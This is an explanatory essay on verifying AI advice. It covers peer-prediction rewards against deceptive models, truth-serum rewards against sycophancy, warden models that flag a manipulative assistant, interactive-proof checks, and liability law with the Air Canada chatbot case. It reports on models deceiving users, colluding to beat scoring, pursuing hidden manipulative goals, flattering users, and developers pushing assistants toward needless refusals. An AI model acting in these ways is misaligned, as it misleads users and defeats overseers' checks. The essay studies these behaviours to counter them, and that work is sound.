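Suppose two models study the same pair of medicines. Half of all pairs are safe, and each model independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. If both report honestly, their answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Before seeing the first model's answer, the expert thinks the second is equally likely to answer "safe" or "harmful". After seeing it, the expert puts the chance of a match at 68% and a mismatch at 32%. The first model scores ln(0.68/0.50), or 0.31, for a match and ln(0.32/0.50), or −0.45, for a mismatch. The table gives the first model's average score if the second is honest and the expert expects honesty from both.

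| What the first model reports | Chance of a match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its honest conclusion | 68% | 0.07 |
| Always "safe" | 50% | −0.07 |
| The opposite of its conclusion | 32% | −0.21 |

Honesty earns the highest reward, even though nobody has looked up whether any pair is safe. If everyone agrees on how likely the various answers are, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that this holds approximately even when models disagree about those probabilities, provided there are enough participants and experts with varied views.

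They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training with a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

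A weaker expert often worked better than a stronger one. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone hardly needs a witness, so honest and lying witnesses earn similar scores. A lie harms the prediction more when the juror knows little and depends on the witness.

Scores that distinguish honest from deceptive models don't necessarily identify correct answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, but when a model of that size judged answers directly, the correlation was 0.24. Averaged by subject, scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Developers would need some questions with known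 answers to find an expert that works, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

### Models that make the same mistake

The main objection is that answers can predict each other without being true. Suppose the two models learned about medicines from the same unreliable website, so their conclusions always match. If the expert knows this, each answer earns ln(1/0.50), or 0.69, about ten times what the honest, independent answers earned. Models that coordinate on false answers could benefit in the same way.

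One version of this objection is that the method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. Qiu and colleagues answer it by repeating the tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Small experts could still distinguish the honest models from the deceptive ones. The method also worked against the misleading question-answering model that Wen and colleagues trained.

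Their other results limit this reply. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half of the four participants. With a much smaller expert, honest models usually still scored higher, but the researchers acknowledge that their theorems don't cover collusion. The reply also applies only to models that knowingly deceive, because the theory rewards a model for reporting what it believes, even when that belief is a common misconception.

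### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted. Its information score is

ln( actual share / predicted share ),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

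*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses this as a training reward. The respondents are several answers that one model gives to the same question. Suppose a user insists that aspirin and ibuprofen never interfere, and the model produces ten answers. Seven agree with the user and three correct him, but every answer predicts that eight in ten will agree. Each answer that agrees gets ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13, and each that corrects him gets ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41. The second score, which depends on the predictions, is the same for all ten, so training favours the correction even though most answers agree with the user. If the answers had predicted that only six in ten would agree, agreeing would have scored higher.

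After training, the model changed its answers to true-or-false questions under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that train on known answers achieved comparable results with considerably less computing. The benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the score for predictions. A related reward that doesn't use predictions but gives rarer answers a higher reward also worked, and the researchers conjecture that rewarding rarity reduces sycophancy.

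Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that if all the answers coordinate by following a symmetric rule agreed in advance, they can't earn a higher information score than truthful answers would. But "truthful" here means that an answer reports what the model believes. If all ten answers call the two drugs safe together because the model has wrongly learned that they are, all ten earn the same reward and training doesn't correct the mistake. The method seems best suited to a model that has learned about the 8-hour wait but drops it when the user objects.

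### A second model that warns the user

A second model can also help after training, when the user reads the answer. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a *warden*, a model that reads a conversation and privately warns the user if it detects manipulation. The warden can't see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages.

In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions after talking to an assistant. They hired a candidate, chose an investment, picked a business strategy and decided which files a coding assistant could access. In half the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The effect was smallest for hiring, where the 19-percentage-point fall wasn't statistically significant. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was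 weaker than the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash. In simulations with other models, even much weaker wardens cut manipulation by an average of 21.2 percentage points.

The warden also interfered with honest advice. Among people who talked to a helpful assistant, it reduced the share who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden that prevents 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes 8.6 per 100 honest ones is worthwhile only if more than about a fifth of conversations are manipulative. For most assistants, the share is probably well below that. This estimate slightly overstates the harm the warden does, because users who refused a helpful coding assistant access to a folder often found a reasonable alternative, such as uploading single files.

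The study instructed the assistant to manipulate people, which tends to leave signs in the conversation. A model that has drifted toward plausible falsehoods may not leave any. "Yes, they are safe to take together" contains no pressure or flattery, so a warden would need information about the drug interaction to detect the error. Using the warden's warnings as a training penalty would also favour manipulation it misses, as with any imperfect detector.

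### Accepting an answer only after enough checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a procedure that offers a guarantee about how often a false answer gets through, which debates, critics and wardens do not. It is based on the *interactive proof* from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The user picks checks and the model supplies the details. The user accepts the answer only if enough checks succeed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

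The guarantee requires a known limit on how often a false answer can pass each check, whatever the model says. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices (tables of numbers). The user can multiply both sides of the claim by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results match. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, even if only one entry is wrong. A false claim therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests, each with a new random list.

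People also make mistakes while checking. If the user makes an error in 2% of tests, a false claim still has at most about a 4% chance of passing all five, and a true claim has at least about a 90% chance. With ten tests, a false claim has at most about a 0.1% chance of passing, but the minimum for a true claim also falls, to about 82%, because each extra test is another chance for the user to reject it by mistake. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks keeps both kinds of error within set limits although one large check with the same total effort wouldn't.

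Random checks, like random audits of long answers, easily miss an error that affects only one part. If a conference schedule has 20 requirements and one conflict, a checker who picks requirements at random, with repeats, needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Going through the whole list takes only 20.

The user of the procedure must supply the error limits, which nobody knows for most advice. For instance, no random test has a known probability of revealing that the answer about aspirin left out coated tablets. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model as the verifier. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

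## Making developers and advisers liable for false advice

Liability makes the adviser, or the firm behind it, pay for the harm after someone acts on a false answer, whereas audits, critics and interactive proofs are meant to catch the answer beforehand. In the credence-goods experiment, liability did more than any other rule to make markets work, but the experimenters enforced it perfectly. In real life, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the advice and prove the connection.

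### From a heart attack to a different model

Suppose an assistant tells many people that they can take aspirin and ibuprofen together at any time of day. Liability will change that answer only if the advice harms someone who then discovers the cause and proves it. A firm must then pay and respond by changing what it rewards in training, and the new reward must change the answer.

Liability can only deter falsehoods that eventually come to light. False advice of this kind usually goes undiscovered, because even people who have a heart attack have no reason to suspect the ibuprofen.

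People harmed by false advice may be unable to prove that it caused the harm, even if everyone knows that the advice was false. Suppose, as before, that the advice raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. Of 10,000 people who follow it, 150 have a heart attack within a year, and 50 of them would not have had one without the advice. Each of the 150 can show only a one-in-three chance that the advice caused their heart attack. If the court requires them to show that it more likely than not did, all 150 lose.

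The firm may also avoid paying. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by the bank's AI agent. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms can profit from deploying AI whose work nobody has checked, because others bear much of the risk.

A developer that pays damages for false advice may still not change how it trains its assistant. Damages are not part of the training reward, and raters will keep approving answers that wrongly say a medicine is safe until the developer intervenes. The developer may instead add a disclaimer or a filter that blocks questions about medicines, since either is cheaper than hiring pharmacists to check answers.

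However, liability gives the developer a stronger motive to check answers. In the earlier inspection game, 5% of answers were false in equilibrium. If the threat of damages doubled the value of catching a falsehood, that share would fall to 2.5%.

### Damages that match the harm

Suppose the false advice causes 20 heart attacks a year, each doing $500,000 worth of harm, and the developer could prevent them by spending $1 million on checks. The total harm is $10 million, so the checks are well worth their cost. But if only 5% of victims discover the cause and prove it, the developer's expected liability for each heart attack is

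chance of paying × damages = 0.05 × $500,000 = $25,000.

For all 20 heart attacks this comes to $500,000, so the developer saves money by leaving the answer as it is.

The standard solution is to divide the harm by the chance of paying, which gives damages of $10 million per successful claim. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, traces this rule to Becker (1968) and Polinsky and Shavell (2000), and cites Craswell's (1999) warning that a single multiplier gives the wrong damages when some cases are easier to detect than others.

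For example, suppose that victims can prove half of the harm from wrong doses, which make people ill the same day, but only 1% of the harm from drug interactions that take years to show. If both kinds do equal harm, the average chance of proof is 25.5%. Multiplying damages by 1/0.255 makes the developer pay, on average, about twice the harm from wrong doses but only 4% of the harm from slow interactions. The developer then has good reason to correct mistakes about doses but almost none to correct mistakes about slow interactions.

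Higher damages also stop adding to deterrence once they exceed what the firm can pay, a point Bauer credits to Summers (1983) and Shavell (1986). In the example, at least one of the 20 victims has a 64% chance of winning. A start-up with $1.5 million in assets and insurance would therefore lose at most about $960,000 on average, however high the damages, so it still wouldn't spend $1 million on checks. Bauer also cites Che and Spier (2008), who show that entrepreneurs may arrange their finances to keep assets out of claimants' reach.

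### Guarantees and refusals

A firm can also accept liability voluntarily. Grossman showed in his 1981 paper on disclosure how a warranty can signal quality. Suppose one adviser's work fails 1% of the time and another's fails 5% of the time. A promise to pay $1,000 for each failure costs the first adviser an average of $10 per client and the second $50. If clients will pay $30 extra for the guarantee, only the better adviser offers it.

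The signal depends on clients discovering failures. If they discover only one in 20, the promise costs the two advisers $0.50 and $2.50, and both can profitably offer it. The promised payment would have to rise to $20,000 to distinguish them again. Guarantees can also weaken demand for good advisers. Bauer, drawing on Spence (1977), points out that a client who expects full compensation has little reason to pay extra for competence.

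Compulsory liability can make an adviser too cautious, because a developer pays for the harm from its mistakes but receives only a small part of the benefit from its good answers. Suppose an answer about taking ibuprofen with aspirin is worth $2 to the average user but earns the developer one cent. If expected damages are three cents, the developer saves money by refusing to answer. A user who gets no answer may still take the ibuprofen at the wrong time, but is unlikely to sue over advice the assistant never gave.

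Li, Ouyang and Zhang, in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, find a similar problem in a credence-goods market where some experts have high costs for major repairs. With liability alone, some major problems go unsolved. If customers can also see which treatment they receive, experts solve more major problems. They sometimes overtreat minor ones, but customers and experts together are still better off.

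### When a professional relies on the model

Doctors and lawyers also use AI systems, and a false answer can harm a patient or client who never saw it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* whether the professional or the developer should pay for the harm.

In their model, a physician chooses between a safe treatment and a risky operation, with advice from an AI system. The system's advice is right when it is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates. The physician can pay to check favourable advice, which exposes some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the physician can't see whether the developer has done so.

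If the physician is liable, she takes the patient's risk fully into account and checks whenever it is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to improve the system, since it can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest, but the physician may stop checking.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples. Operating is worth 4 to the physician. In 30% of cases, the operation would harm the patient by 20 and the physician's reputation by 4. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The total payoff is the benefit minus all harm and costs, including the developer's investment.

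| Initial reliability | Who is liable | Physician checks | Final reliability | Chance of harm | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Physician | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Physician | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | 2.19 |

In this example, developer liability gives the higher total once initial reliability exceeds about 65%. Patients are still harmed more often under that rule, but the physician saves the cost of checking and performs some successful operations that a check would have stopped. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves, with professionals liable at first and developers later.

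When developers are liable, physicians who worry a lot about their reputation may instead check too often, or avoid operations that a liable physician would check and then perform. Better checking can also weaken a developer's incentive to prevent mistakes, because it expects physicians to catch them.

A compromise would make the physician liable unless she checked the advice. But some physicians would then check only to escape liability, and courts would need evidence of the check and perhaps of its result.

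If everyone could observe the system's reliability, making the physician liable would give the best result, because the developer could charge more for a better system. Published error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability. A developer can also commit itself by voluntarily accepting liability. De Chiara and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output.

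A user with a sore back bears the harm himself, so even without liability he has the same reasons to check the answer as a liable physician. But the developer again has no reason to improve it. The model also assumes that harm is always discovered and that whoever is liable pays in full, so both rules would be less effective for advice about aspirin than the model predicts.

### Three limits on a promise to pay

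Bauer examines what happens when professionals use AI and promise to compensate clients if the work fails. If a failure costs the client v, and she can prove a share θ of failures, the promised payment must be at least v/θ to cover her loss on average. The professional's assets and the courts limit how much can be promised.

Proof becomes harder when the reviewer uses the same AI model as the provider, because both may make the same mistake. Bauer writes the share of provable failures as

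θ = θ₀ · (1 − ξκ).

Here θ₀ is the share of failures that an independent reviewer could prove, κ is the share that come from mistakes common to many models, and ξ measures how far the reviewer and provider rely on the same model. Kim and colleagues found, in a study Bauer cites, that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that larger, more accurate models make highly correlated mistakes. If models increasingly share the mistakes that remain as they improve, failures become harder to prove even as they become rarer.

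Suppose the client could lose $100,000, θ₀ is 0.8 and κ is 0.6. With an independent reviewer, the provider must promise $125,000 in damages. If ξ is 0.5, θ falls to 0.56 and the promise must rise to about $179,000. Bauer estimates that courts enforce agreed damages up to about the actual loss in the US, 1.5 times the loss in Austria and three times the loss in England. Both promises are therefore too large for US courts. Austrian courts would enforce only the first, and English courts would enforce both, but the provider would still need enough money to pay.

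Professionals usually rely on insurance for that money. Since January 2026, standard clauses have allowed US insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and at least one insurer has a clause that excludes AI entirely from professional cover. Bauer compares 24 combinations of service and country. The provider's assets are the tighter limit in three of them with insurance and in eleven without it. At ξ = 0.4, the number of combinations in which a large enough promise is possible falls from twelve to four.

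These counts are rough because Bauer assumes that uninsured providers have 15% of the insured amount. With 25%, ten combinations would survive instead of four. Nobody can observe ξ directly, either. The more robust conclusion is that better logs can't make up for a reviewer who shares the provider's blind spots. Bauer therefore recommends requiring reviewers to use different models from the provider's. His argument doesn't apply to work that a program can check, such as a formal proof.

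### The European Union's new rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of fault. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Assistants released earlier stay under the 1985 directive unless an update substantially modifies them.

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose evidence. If proof remains excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect and a causal link are likely. The developer can then try to rebut this. It is unclear whether a one-in-three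 chance that the advice caused a heart attack would count as likely.

The directive compensates for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data, but not for purely economic loss. A user who loses €5,000 by following false tax advice therefore has no claim under it. If false medical advice puts her in hospital, she can claim medical expenses and lost income, provided that the advice counts as a defect in a product.

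That last condition may be the hardest to meet. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's directive treat AI developers as manufacturers but state that information is not a product. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) applied a similar distinction under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, though the reader could still bring other claims, such as one based on fault.

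A developer could argue that an assistant's answer is information too. A claimant could reply that an assistant's purpose is to generate answers, whereas a newspaper only carries its advice. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive doesn't settle whether an assistant's answers count as information, which matters a great deal for medical advice.

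If the directive does apply, developers can't exclude liability by contract, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a better model released later doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. Victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

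For economic losses, users must rely on contracts or national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and the centre-right opposed them.

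### The airline chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded compensation for a purely economic loss. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its answer, passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

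To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove on the balance of probabilities that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and that this had caused a loss. The tribunal rejected what it took to be a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

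This falsehood was unusually easy to discover and prove because the airline's refusal revealed the mistake, its website contradicted the chatbot, and Moffatt had a screenshot. The case also concerned a company whose chatbot dealt with its customers, so it leaves open whether the developer of a general-purpose assistant owes its users a similar duty.

### Lawsuits in the United States

Several US plaintiffs are asking courts to hold OpenAI responsible for medical advice from ChatGPT. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). She died in February 2026 (Hill, 2026, *OpenAI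 Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*). Both suits are in California state courts.

The parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. Proving unlicensed practice wouldn't necessarily prove that the advice caused the injury. In an ordinary negligence claim, plaintiffs generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their harm.

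OpenAI has disputed that it had such a duty in a different kind of case, a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online platforms from liability for content that others provide. De Chiara and colleagues consider it unclear whether the law covers hallucinations. The model generates these false statements itself, although it was trained on text from other people.

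The pastor and the parents could at least connect a serious injury to particular advice, but a user whose aspirin slowly stopped protecting his heart would probably never file a claim.

### Whether liability has changed training

In February 2023, a year before the decision in the Air Canada case, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. A customer's complaint was enough to prompt this response, which concerned only one company's chatbot. Neither this case nor the US complaints provide evidence that liability has changed how a developer trains its models or what advice it allows them to give.

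Researchers could use the new European rules to look for such evidence. The rules cover injuries but not purely economic losses, so they give developers a stronger reason to change medical answers than tax answers. Researchers could put the same questions to assistants in Europe and elsewhere, before and after new versions come under the directive. They would need to score accuracy separately from refusals, because a developer could reduce its liability for advice about aspirin and ibuprofen by training the assistant either to give the timing rule or to say nothing about the two drugs.
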